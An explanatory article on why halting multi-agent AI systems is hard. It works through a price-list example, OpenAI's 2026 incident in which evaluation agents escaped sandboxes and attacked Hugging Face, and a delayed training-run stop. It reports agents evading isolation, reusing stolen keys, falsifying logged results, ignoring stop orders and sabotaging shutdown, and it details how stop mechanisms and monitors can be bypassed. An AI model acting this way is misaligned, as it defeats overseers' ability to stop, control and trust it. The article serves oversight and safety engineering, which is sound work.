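# Emergency halt of multi-agent AI systems: stopping downstream agents, queued work and unfinished checks

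## Why does stopping one agent not stop the system?

An emergency halt of a multi-agent AI system is an attempt to stop a group of AI agents after something in the group has gone wrong. Stopping a group is harder than stopping a single program, which is a mostly solved problem, because the agents work in parallel and read one another's output. When an operator stops the agent that made a mistake, other agents may already be using the mistaken output.

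An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Either can stop while the other keeps running. A model asked to send an e-mail, for example, produces only a request. The legal scholar Perez (2026) stresses in *The Law of Stop* that this request becomes an action only when a conventional program, which holds the e-mail account, carries it out.

In a larger system, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, hands out tasks to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. The orchestrator asks a search agent for market news and company filings, a document agent extracts the revenue figures, a coding agent runs a trend analysis on them, and the orchestrator combines the results. The coding agent is downstream of the document agent because it uses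 the document agent's output. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses such arrangements in a fraction of its training and evaluation work, where it lets models delegate to other agents.

Shared output is anything one agent writes and others read, such as a file, a message, a memory entry or a database record. Messages often travel through a queue, which stores each one until the receiving agent is ready for it. A durable queue keeps its messages even if the sender has shut down. Agents can also share output without anyone having planned it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart used a message board of their own to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

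An external action, such as a payment, an e-mail or a command to a device, changes something outside the agents. Each has a commit point, after which the system can no longer withdraw it on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places this point at the handover of an e-mail for delivery, or at the request that captures a payment. A stop before the commit point can prevent the action, but afterwards the operator can only ask for the money back or send a correction.

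A stop order is a signal to halt some or all of the system. In-flight work is the calls, messages and checks that have begun but not finished when the order arrives. An agent or a piece of work is tainted if it has used an output known or suspected to be bad.

### The wrong price list

Suppose a wholesale firm runs five agents under one orchestrator. At 10:00 the Writer puts a new list of supplier prices in a shared store. For one supplier, it has entered the price of a box of ten as the price of a single item, so the firm will pay ten times too much on any invoice it settles using that price. To save time, the orchestrator lets the Payer settle small invoices immediately but holds large ones until the Checker has approved the list. At 10:06 an operator notices the error and stops the Writer.

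| Agent | Task | Position at 10:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Compiles the price list | List finished; has asked a helper agent to plan next month's orders from it |
| Checker | Compares the list with the suppliers' quotes | Halfway down the list |
| Payer | Pays invoices at the list prices | 12 of 30 small invoices paid, the 13th on its way to the bank; a message from the Writer with a further batch waits in its queue |
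| Mailer | Writes to suppliers about the new prices | Has read the list; letters in draft, none sent |
| Reporter | Prepares a report on energy use in the warehouses | Three hours into the work; has never opened the list |

The stop halts the Writer, but the Writer had finished the list six minutes earlier, so halting it prevents very little.

### Five things that the stop leaves behind

The helper agent keeps planning next month's orders because it received its instructions before 10:06 and has no reason to consult the Writer again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can outlive the process that created it: remote subtasks, queue entries, scheduled jobs, reservations with outside firms, and delegated credentials (digital keys that one agent has passed to another). Tomašev and colleagues conclude that being able to interrupt single agents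 is not enough for a collective. The system must also track every process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere.

The Payer will still open the message in its queue when it finishes the current batch. Zhu and Wang construct a hypothetical case, using only ordinary mechanisms, in which an operator's screen suggests that a task has stopped although its work can continue. The task has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes its access token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. The confirmation shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, and the exit shows only that one process ended. Revocation means that the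 issuer no longer honours that particular token, but credentials derived from it may still work, and a provider may still complete work it had already accepted.

The 13th payment is an external action under way. If the bank has already captured it, no order inside the firm will bring it back; if not, the operator may have a second or two to stop it. The operator may not be able to tell which is true, and the software may report it wrongly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which tests the software around a model, describes three trials in which someone interrupted a 30-second command. In all three, the software immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and completed its side effect. Three trials on one program can't establish how common the fault is, but they show that software can report a stop while the command is still running.

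Operators tend to assume otherwise. Khan spells out four guarantees that people read into the stop functions of agent software:

- nothing acts while a run waits for a human's approval;
- a rejected action never happens;
- a resumed run performs each action at most once;
- once the operator has seen a cancellation or a timeout take effect, no further action of that run lands.

A 13th payment would breach the last of them if it reached the bank at 10:07, after a confirmed cancellation of the Payer, but in the example the operator has not tried to cancel the Payer.

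The Checker is still halfway through a list that the firm no longer wants, and the orchestrator will release the large invoices if the list passes. If the Checker compares only a sample of lines, it may miss the bad one and approve the list at 10:10, four minutes after the operator found the error. If somebody has put a corrected list in the store by then, a late "fail" on the old version could block the new one. Killing the Checker does not solve the problem either, because software may record the unfinished check as a pass or a fail. In the tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, when a stop closed an open approval request, the model later received the message "denied, do not retry", although no human had denied anything.

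The last leftover is the wrong price in the working memory of the Payer and the Mailer, which have already read the list. Deleting the file from the shared store does not remove the price from their memory. This leftover is probably the most important, because most of the harm it can do would come from actions that do not exist yet. The Mailer, for example, has sent no letters, and an operator who searched the outgoing mail at 10:06 would find nothing to cancel.

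*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a device schedule with one corrupted entry, and an assistant that answered users' requests and switched a desk lamp read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted, 7 wrong lamp commands had gone through, and 13 more were still preventable (all medians). Blocking the schedule at its source at that point prevented none of the 13. Of 76 harmful actions that were still preventable at the time of the alert, the agents had issued only one.

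Zhan and colleagues also tested the cancel function of Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, on workflows with planted faults. Cancelling only the faulty agent kept the rest of the run free of harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. That fraction should not be applied to working deployments, because the workflows used scripted programs instead of language models and the researchers were comparing the cancel function with their own system. But the cause of the failures probably applies there too. Every harmful action that got through came from a downstream agent that had read the bad data before the alert, and finding such agents requires a record of which agent read what.

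### The opposite error

An operator who knows all this may decide to stop all five agents at once. In the same Agent2Agent tests, cancelling every task prevented further harmful actions in all 42 runs, but the median share of at-risk healthy work preserved was 0%. The firm would lose the Reporter's three hours of work on a subject unrelated to prices.

The Payer is the more serious problem. Suppose the general stop takes effect after the bank has accepted the 13th payment but before the Payer has entered it in the firm's ledger. The bank's records then show 13 payments and the ledger 12. Khan notes that several agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, resume an interrupted step by running it again from the start, so anything the step did before the interruption can happen twice. On restart, the Payer may well pay the 13th supplier again, an error caused by the stop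 rather than by the wrong price list.

Older industries have the same problem. Perez draws a comparison with process plants, where a running reaction keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. Even an escalator's emergency button can injure riders if someone presses it without cause.

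Some agents also belong to more than one job. If the helper agent that plans next month's orders also computes tables for the Reporter, stopping it cancels valid work, but leaving it running lets the Writer's tainted task continue. Zhu and Wang argue that the helper may continue only work covered by a separate, still valid permission, and that the system must close whatever depended on the permission the operator withdrew.

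### Four meanings of "halt"

Much of the difficulty is that "halt" can mean several things. A person who orders one may want no new model output, no new external action, no running process, or a return to a safe state, and these goals call for different measures. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and an interruption at any one of them is only partial.

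The firm's model provider refuses all further requests, so the five agents produce no new model output. But at 10:01 the Payer's program received its instruction to pay 30 invoices, and it doesn't need a model to pay the remaining 17. Processes keep running, money keeps leaving the firm, and the accounts get worse.

To prevent **new external action**, the firm closes the gateway that every payment and letter must pass through. The models behind it keep producing text and the programs keep running. The Payer's program may retry the refused payments or look for another tool that does the same job, as Perez warns, so this works only if the gateway is the only way out. The 12 payments already made stand, including any overpayments.

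Work can continue after the firm shuts down the servers on which its agents run. If the Payer had scheduled some payments with the bank for 18:00, the bank will still execute them. Zhu and Wang point out more generally that a timer or a prepared operation can still commit when every process is idle. The model may also keep producing output for a moment, because it usually runs on another company's servers, which can still be answering a request sent just before the shutdown. If the firm cuts the power instead, it risks corrupting the logs that record which invoices it had paid.

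The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can bring it "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act does not specify what counts as safe. For the firm, a reasonable definition would be that every payment is either complete and recorded or never begun, every overpayment has a claim for its return, and no agent still works from the wrong list. The firm can reach that state by suspending the Payer, the Mailer, the Checker and the helper, clearing their queues and their copies of the list, restoring yesterday's prices, and comparing the ledger with the bank's records. The Reporter can keep running throughout. Even if it calls its model and publishes a finished chapter on the firm's website, which is an external action, the system is still in a safe state by that definition.

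In the price list case, blocking external actions is the urgent goal because the firm cannot take back payments or letters. Shutting down the processes can wait, and may do damage if done before someone has established what the bank accepted. The order could differ if, for example, an agent were copying itself to new machines, since ending the processes might then matter as much as closing the gateway.

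## What happened when real agent systems had to be stopped in 2026?

OpenAI twice had to stop its own agents in 2026. In July, agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. In September, a training run continued after a monitor raised an alert about it. Staff stopped the agents late in both cases, but the delays arose at different points.

A halt is a chain of five links, and a failure at any of them is enough to keep agents running:

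- detection: a monitor or a person notices the activity;
- interpretation: someone understands that it is dangerous;
- authority: someone who may order a stop decides to do so;
- delivery: the order takes effect on every agent and process that should stop;
- prevention of restart: the same activity does not begin again afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a given flaw to break into software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents all fetched software packages from one shared repository inside OpenAI, which they used first to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet.

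The agents had little reason to stop by themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

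| Date (UTC) | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | First sign | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | First alert and decision | A security monitor flags a network scan; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Second alert | Agent traffic knocks out the repository; responders find that someone has gained administrator access to it |
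| 5–6 July | First stop | OpenAI takes the repository offline, revokes the agents' credentials and brings up a fresh copy |
| 7 July | Restart | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Recurrence | New agents reach the internet and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Harm | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 19 July | Third alert and stop order | Alert at 12:03; responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
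| 20–29 July | Actual stop | OpenAI blocks the test, then shuts down the research model and its relatives |

### What people knew in June

On 27 June, the monitor flagged the scan, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository to exchange messages and get into the network. The responders therefore had a fairly good description of what would go wrong two weeks later. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI does not explain why. They may have thought network scanning was normal in a hacking test.

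It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run on their own authority. After the incident, OpenAI planned to clarify who may decide to pause or terminate an activity, so the rules were probably vague at the time.

On 5 July the leaders handling the outage knew less than some of their colleagues had known in May and June. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know that the message board existed or realize the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software. Their teams blocked the route to administrator access, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the repository.

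Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. These were separate failures, since staff saw the board in June and let the run continue, while leaders missed it in July. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed the June decision.

### Why the first stop did not last

The rebuild on 6 July erased the messages on the old board as a side effect. OpenAI had also paused some evaluations while it investigated. So for a short time, the agents had neither their messages nor their stolen access.

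The first of the new agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, less than three days after the wipe, some of them were again exchanging messages on a board in the repository. OpenAI dates the first message of this new period to 16:01. At about 23:00, another agent, unaware of the first board, started a second one, which became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

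In the price list example, deleting the file failed because agents still held the wrong price in working memory. The agents of 8 July had started afresh, with no memory of the old board. But OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training during the weeks when the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels to work together, and training had reinforced this. If this explains what the agents did on 8 July, the habit was in the model itself, and deleting messages could not have removed it. METR did not check the explanation, because the origin of the behaviour in training was outside its remit.

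Other causes also remained after the rebuild. Agents still shared one repository, and many still faced tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but these failures showed only that those particular requests no longer worked. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent got through another way.

The failure to prevent a restart began with the earlier misinterpretation of the problem. If the problem seems to be a faulty repository, people can reasonably resume work once they have repaired it. But anyone who knew that agents meant to be isolated had been coordinating for weeks would want to find out why before launching tens of thousands more.

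### How the attack ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. It learned of its agents' part in it a week after the worst was over.

The biggest interruption came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, since none of them had discussed running out of budget together, but it does not know which process or why. Activity on the board fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued, and on 13 July agents copied source code from Hugging Face's private repositories. Hugging Face then revoked their access, and at its request the cloud company Modal closed off a customer's sandbox that the agents had been using as a base.

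Some agents did not recognise the lockout as a stop. One saw its requests fail, concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. Such an agent does no harm while it waits, but it will resume work if access is restored.

Ending an agent did not end its project either. The founder of the main board had a limited budget, so when a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left, the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished plans. The successor then handed out hundreds of assignments. Other agents left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agents had finished. METR also mentions a later wave of agents, after 13 July, that rediscovered the board and adopted techniques from the first wave.

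The same thing happened on OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups had never exchanged a message, so shared files were enough to spread the attack, even between models.

The agents also tried to stop one another, with mixed results. They posted orders such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work. In one case, an agent asked permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first appears to have obeyed. In another, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when no one answered in time. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to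 sign their orders cryptographically, but METR found at least one that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These orders passed between agents already engaged in an attack, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would have treated an order from OpenAI. They do show that a stop order is unreliable when it is only a message that the recipient may read late or ignore.

### The second stop

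The 19 July alert was about unusual use of accounts connected with the repository. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say how long responders spent understanding the alert, reaching a decision and finding the runs.

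Carrying out the stop took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. One account, which an agent had created at 16:48 the previous afternoon, remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after the stopping began. OpenAI also changed ExploitGym so that nobody could launch it. This guarded against a restart better than the early July measures because it did not depend on having found every flaw.

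OpenAI also restricted the container service, which supplies the sandboxes. At first it denied all outgoing network access. It also cut the sandboxes off from the package repository, then removed the repository from the service. OpenAI does not describe shutting down the whole service.

On 23 July staff reported that everything running on the research model's family was down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had little traffic, so the 23 July report had been wrong for six days. Nothing suggests that the overlooked version did any harm, but responders can miss anything absent from the list of what is running. OpenAI says it is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test, which suggests that responders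 had no adequate tool of this kind in July.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring software, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. An extra day would have helped only if someone had used it to stop the runs, and the alert of 27 June had already given staff two weeks. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes.

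### What independent evidence there is

METR's investigation supports much of the account of what the agents did, but it did not cover OpenAI's detection, response or planned repairs. The accounts of the June alert, the advice not to stop, the restart and the hours lost on 19 July therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements and logs.

The check had limits even on the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that the company supplied, only one of them from before the wipe of 6 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR thinks a full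 investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. All the falsifications METR noticed were small tests, but an operator who confirms a halt by reading a log still needs to be sure that the halted agents could not have written to it.

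The best outside evidence comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own side. When Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes on 20 July, both investigations had found the same stolen credentials and the same external storage account. The intrusion itself is therefore well established, but this evidence cannot show who at OpenAI knew what, or when.

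### The training run of September

The second incident is shorter, and the order of events was as follows:

1. A monitor raised an alert about a training run at OpenAI.
2. A reviewer acknowledged the alert.
3. The run continued, because nothing stopped it automatically.
4. About two and a half hours later, staff shut it down by hand.

The problem was detected and the alert reached a reviewer. The response failed somewhere between the reviewer and the training run, but the sequence of events doesn't show where. The reviewer may have mistaken the alert for a false alarm. The reviewer may instead have recognized the danger but lacked the authority to end the run. Or someone may have given the stop order early, but it didn't get through and the run continued. More training for reviewers would help in the first case but not in the third.

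An automatic stop can fail if acknowledging the alert is enough to cancel it. In August, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it alerted did not respond within a short time. Such a safeguard helps when a reviewer is asleep. It would not have been triggered in September, even if OpenAI had extended it to training runs, because a reviewer did respond. To close the gap, the countdown to an automatic stop would have to continue after the acknowledgement, until someone either halts the run or records a decision to let it go on.

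Like the history of the July response, this account rests largely on OpenAI's own logs. It also does not establish what the agents did during the two and a half hours, or whether any work they had started continued after the shutdown.

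## How does a stop order reach every agent, and must the agents cooperate?

The simplest stop order is a sentence asking the agent to stop. An operator can usually send one without changing any software, and an agent that obeys can finish its current step cleanly and report what it has done. But this works only if the agent notices the sentence and acts on it.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether models obey a stop order. An agent logged in to a server and ran a harmless health check of about four steps, covering disk space, memory, running time and the busiest processes, and then summarized the results. After the agent's first or second command, the test software gave it a stop order, which told any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The order appeared at the end of the command's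 output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. A control group did the same job without a stop order.

None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. After the order, they issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. All 20 agents in the control group also completed the job, so the order had no visible effect on what the agents did.

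The position of the order affected only whether the agents noticed it. None of the 20 agents mentioned it when it appeared in the command's output. When it came in the conversation, all 20 mentioned it but still carried on. They typically finished the remaining commands and wrote the summary before mentioning the request to stop, sometimes with an apology.

Other models behave differently. Munirathinam repeated the test with the stop order in the command's output, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. On a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in a combined 8 of 100.

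A model's behaviour at login is also a poor guide to its behaviour during a task. In a separate test, agents received a notice at login to stay out of the server. GPT-4o-mini obeyed it in all 20 trials, although it never stopped mid-task. Munirathinam suggests that an agent with a task under way has a competing reason to continue. Gemini doesn't fit this explanation well, since it obeyed the login notice in only 11 of 20 trials, compared with 16 mid-task, but with so few trials the difference could be chance.

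The study has two weaknesses. The task was short and involved only reading data, so an agent that ran two more harmless commands and then reported the order may have been winding down rather than defying it. More importantly, nobody had told the agents in advance that such a notice had authority. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and files, so developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output. An agent that ignores a stop order at the bottom of a disk report may be doing what its developer wanted, since obeying such orders would let anyone who can write text the agent reads halt it. This excuses the agents that overlooked the order in the output, but not the 20 that read it in the conversation and continued.

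### Why a request cannot be the only means

Even a fairly obedient model leaves many agents running in a large group. Gemini stopped 80% of the time on the server. If each agent independently stopped at that rate, a group of five would stop completely about one time in three. In a group of 700, about 140 agents would keep running.

Text also reaches an agent only when its model next reads something. In the price list example, an ordinary program sends the payments for the Payer's 30 invoices, and no model reads any messages while it runs. A stop order in the Payer's conversation would go unread until the batch was complete.

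Other text can also override the order. GPT-4o obeyed the login notice in all five trials when it had only the task, but it went ahead in four out of five when its instructions also claimed that the server's owner had authorised the check. That may have been the right decision for an agent with real authorisation. In a multi-agent system, though, agents constantly receive instructions from one another, and a routine "continue" from the orchestrator could arrive just after a stop order. Studies of shutdown resistance have also found that some models sabotage the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

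Munirathinam therefore tested a method that doesn't depend on the model complying. An agent works in a loop in which the model requests a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model requests the next one. Munirathinam added an interceptor, a small program that scans each output before it reaches the model and ends the loop if the output contains the stop order's fixed opening marker. The interceptor stopped all 120 agents before they took another action. Without it, agents on the same task took 195 actions after the order.

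The 120 out of 120 result shows that the interceptor worked with six different models, but it isn't a finding about agents, because the interceptor always halts an agent once the marker appears. It didn't halt any of the 60 agents that received no stop order. However, it would halt an agent on a forged marker as reliably as on a real one, and it has no effect on a program that an agent has started outside the loop.

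The agents don't have to cooperate as long as something else controls whether they can act. A written request to stop is still worth sending, because some models obey it and can leave their work in better order than a sudden interruption would.

### Six ways to deliver the order

In a hypothetical system of 700 agents, about as many as took part in the July attack, each agent acts once every ten seconds. An operator could deliver a stop order to them in at least six ways.

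The order can travel down the delegation tree, which records which agent gave work to which. The orchestrator sends the order to the agents it gave work to, each of them passes it to its own helpers, and so on. This method doesn't require a complete list of agents, but it can be slow. Suppose the orchestrator is one of the 700 and has nine direct helpers, each of those has nine more, and the other 609 agents are on the level below. If every agent finishes its current step before passing the order on, the bottom level may not stop for 40 seconds, and the system may take almost 2,700 actions in the meantime. If one of the nine direct helpers has crashed, about 77 agents below it never receive the order.

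The tree also misses any agent that got its work some other way. Tomašev and colleagues think capable groups of agents might form without a central orchestrator, because agents can find and use one another's skills directly. Such a group would have no agent at the top to send the stop order.

A broadcast goes to all agents at once, so a crashed agent doesn't keep the others from receiving it. The delay is the transmission time plus the time each agent needs to finish its current step. The weakness of a broadcast is that it misses any agent not on the recipient list. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it overlooked one version for six days, and a broadcast would have missed that version too if nobody had listed it. Missing even a few agents matters. If a broadcast reaches 99% of the 700 agents, the remaining seven take 2,520 actions in the next hour, more than all 700 take in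 35 seconds.

With a stop flag, the operator changes one value in a shared place, and the software around each agent reads it before every action. The software may read the flag just before the operator changes it and act just after, so at worst each agent completes the action it has just begun, which makes 700 actions in the example. The flag doesn't stop programs that don't check it, such as a script that an agent started earlier. Agents must not be able to change the flag, so OpenAI's package repository would have been a bad place for one in July, when agents gained administrator access there.

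A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. The operator stops an agent by refusing the next renewal. Gray and Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across several computers. Leases also suit an emergency halt because the operator doesn't have to find an agent to stop it. This works even for an agent that nobody has listed, as long as it can't do anything important without a lease.

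The delay depends on the length of the lease. If the lease lasts 60 seconds and all 700 agents renewed just before the stop order, they can take 4,200 more actions, or about half as many if the renewals are spread evenly. A shorter lease reduces the delay but increases traffic, from about 12 renewals a second with a 60-second lease to 700 a second with a one-second lease. The gateway or service that carries out the action should check the expiry time itself, because a program that freezes for two minutes may resume in the middle of an action without noticing that its lease has run out.

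The operator can also revoke an agent's credentials so that the services it uses refuse its requests, wherever the agent is running. A service that checks every request with the issuer can refuse at once. Others accept a signed credential until its expiry time, which may be hours away. Revocation doesn't stop actions that need no credential, or actions that use credentials the operator doesn't know the agent has. This was a serious gap in July, when the agents worked with stolen keys.

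Finally, the operator can stop supplying the agents with model output. An agent without its model cannot interpret an error message or look for another way around an obstacle, so this is probably the most valuable measure against an agent that is trying to get out. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work before deciding whether it could safely resume. This measure doesn't stop a program such as the Payer's, which already has its instructions and doesn't need a model.

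The six methods differ most when part of the network fails:

| Method | What happens to an agent that the order cannot reach |
|---|---|
| Delegation tree | It continues, and so do all agents below the break |
| Broadcast | It continues |
| Stop flag | It continues or stops, depending on what the designers chose for a flag that the software cannot read |
| Lease | It stops when the lease runs out |
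| Revoked credentials | A service that has to ask the issuer can refuse the agent; a service that checks credentials by itself accepts them until they expire |
| Refusal of model output | It gets no output if the part of the system that runs the model refuses all requests it cannot check |

An agent that receives no message must stop if it runs on a lease, whereas it carries on under the tree or the broadcast. The lease is therefore safer in an attack, but an ordinary network fault also stops every healthy agent. The Reporter would lose only time, but the Payer might again stop between making a payment and recording it. Its software can reduce that risk by starting a payment only if the lease has enough time left to pay and record the result.

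Combining several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues argue that layers of defence in general give good protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If a broadcast and a revocation use the same incomplete list of agents, they will miss the same agents. A lease that the payment gateway checks doesn't depend on that list, so it would add more protection.

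### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that refuses model output one job at a time. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects all the company's research work that runs models, including training, evaluation and data processing. The part of the infrastructure that runs a model and produces its output is called the inference engine. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence, which is roughly as follows:

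1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code registers with Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room gives the job a unique ID.
3. The code attaches this ID to every request for model output.
4. Before answering a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
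5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
6. When the job's code sends its next request, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses to answer.

None of these steps stops the job's own code, which can keep sending requests. It can also carry out commands that the model requested before the stop, and scripts that an agent wrote earlier can keep running. Control Room therefore prevents the model from making new decisions, but preventing external actions also requires blocking the job's network access or shutting down its processes.

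Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI placed the stop in the inference engine because it considers the code for research jobs, which many different people write and often change, unsuitable for a critical safety function. A stop inside that code would work only if every researcher included it and never broke it by accident. The inference layer has fewer and more uniform paths, and all requests for output pass through them. The method therefore needs no cooperation from the agent and very little from the researcher. The research code also keeps running after the stop, so it can still save logs and results.

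The stop can take up to 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition, which measures the time from when Control Room receives the instruction to when the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers that OpenAI uses to cope with the number of permission checks. If an engine received permission for a job one second before the stop, it can presumably rely on the stored answer until that expires, so a cached permission works much like a short lease. OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would mean either checking every request afresh or deleting stored permissions as soon as a job is stopped.

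Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning engines refuse all requests when they cannot get permission from it. OpenAI intends this to apply whether Control Room has broken down or an attacker has disabled it. The second case matters because agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure in July. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut off its own model along with everyone else's. However, a fault in this one central service can halt all research, and frequent faults would give staff a reason to look for ways around it.

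Control Room can block output only on engines that request its permission, so a model running outside the system would escape the stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that OpenAI constantly checks for such models. These checks might have found the overlooked version of the research model sooner. The Insider also reports that, when the system was announced, the fail-closed rule applied to research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days.

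A stop applies to a job ID, and all models and engines working under that ID stop together. This is convenient if an entire job has gone wrong, but if the ID covers many agents, those working properly lose their model too. Agents in another job are unaffected even if they have read a bad output from the first, so the operator has to identify that second job separately. In July, for example, stopping the first agents' job would not have kept later agents from using the keys left behind.

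Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the models behind OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown systems. Control Room has no control over other companies' models, and OpenAI's model contacted one of these during the September run. If an agent's program can still reach an outside model, the agent may be able to continue using that model.

The evidence that all this works comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent test results, how often it has used Control Room, or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The 35 seconds are best read as the limit OpenAI says the system keeps to. Test results under heavy load, or against an agent trying to obtain another job's ID, would be more informative.

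### How many actions fit into the delay?

The 700 hypothetical agents take 70 actions a second between them. The number of actions they can take before they stop depends on the delay:

| Delay | Possible cause | Actions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Every agent finishes the step it has begun | 700 |
| 35 seconds | Control Room's cache | 2,450 |
| 60 seconds | Every agent has just renewed a one-minute lease | 4,200 |
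| 30 minutes | Staff review an alert before ordering the stop | 126,000 |
| 2.5 hours | A delay as long as that of the September run | 630,000 |

OpenAI's rule sets a 30-minute limit for reviewing alerts. If the agents keep running during the review and the stop order comes at the end of it, the cache delay adds 2,450 actions to the 126,000 taken during the review. Eliminating that delay would prevent less than 2% of the total. Shortening the review by one minute would prevent more, 4,200 actions.

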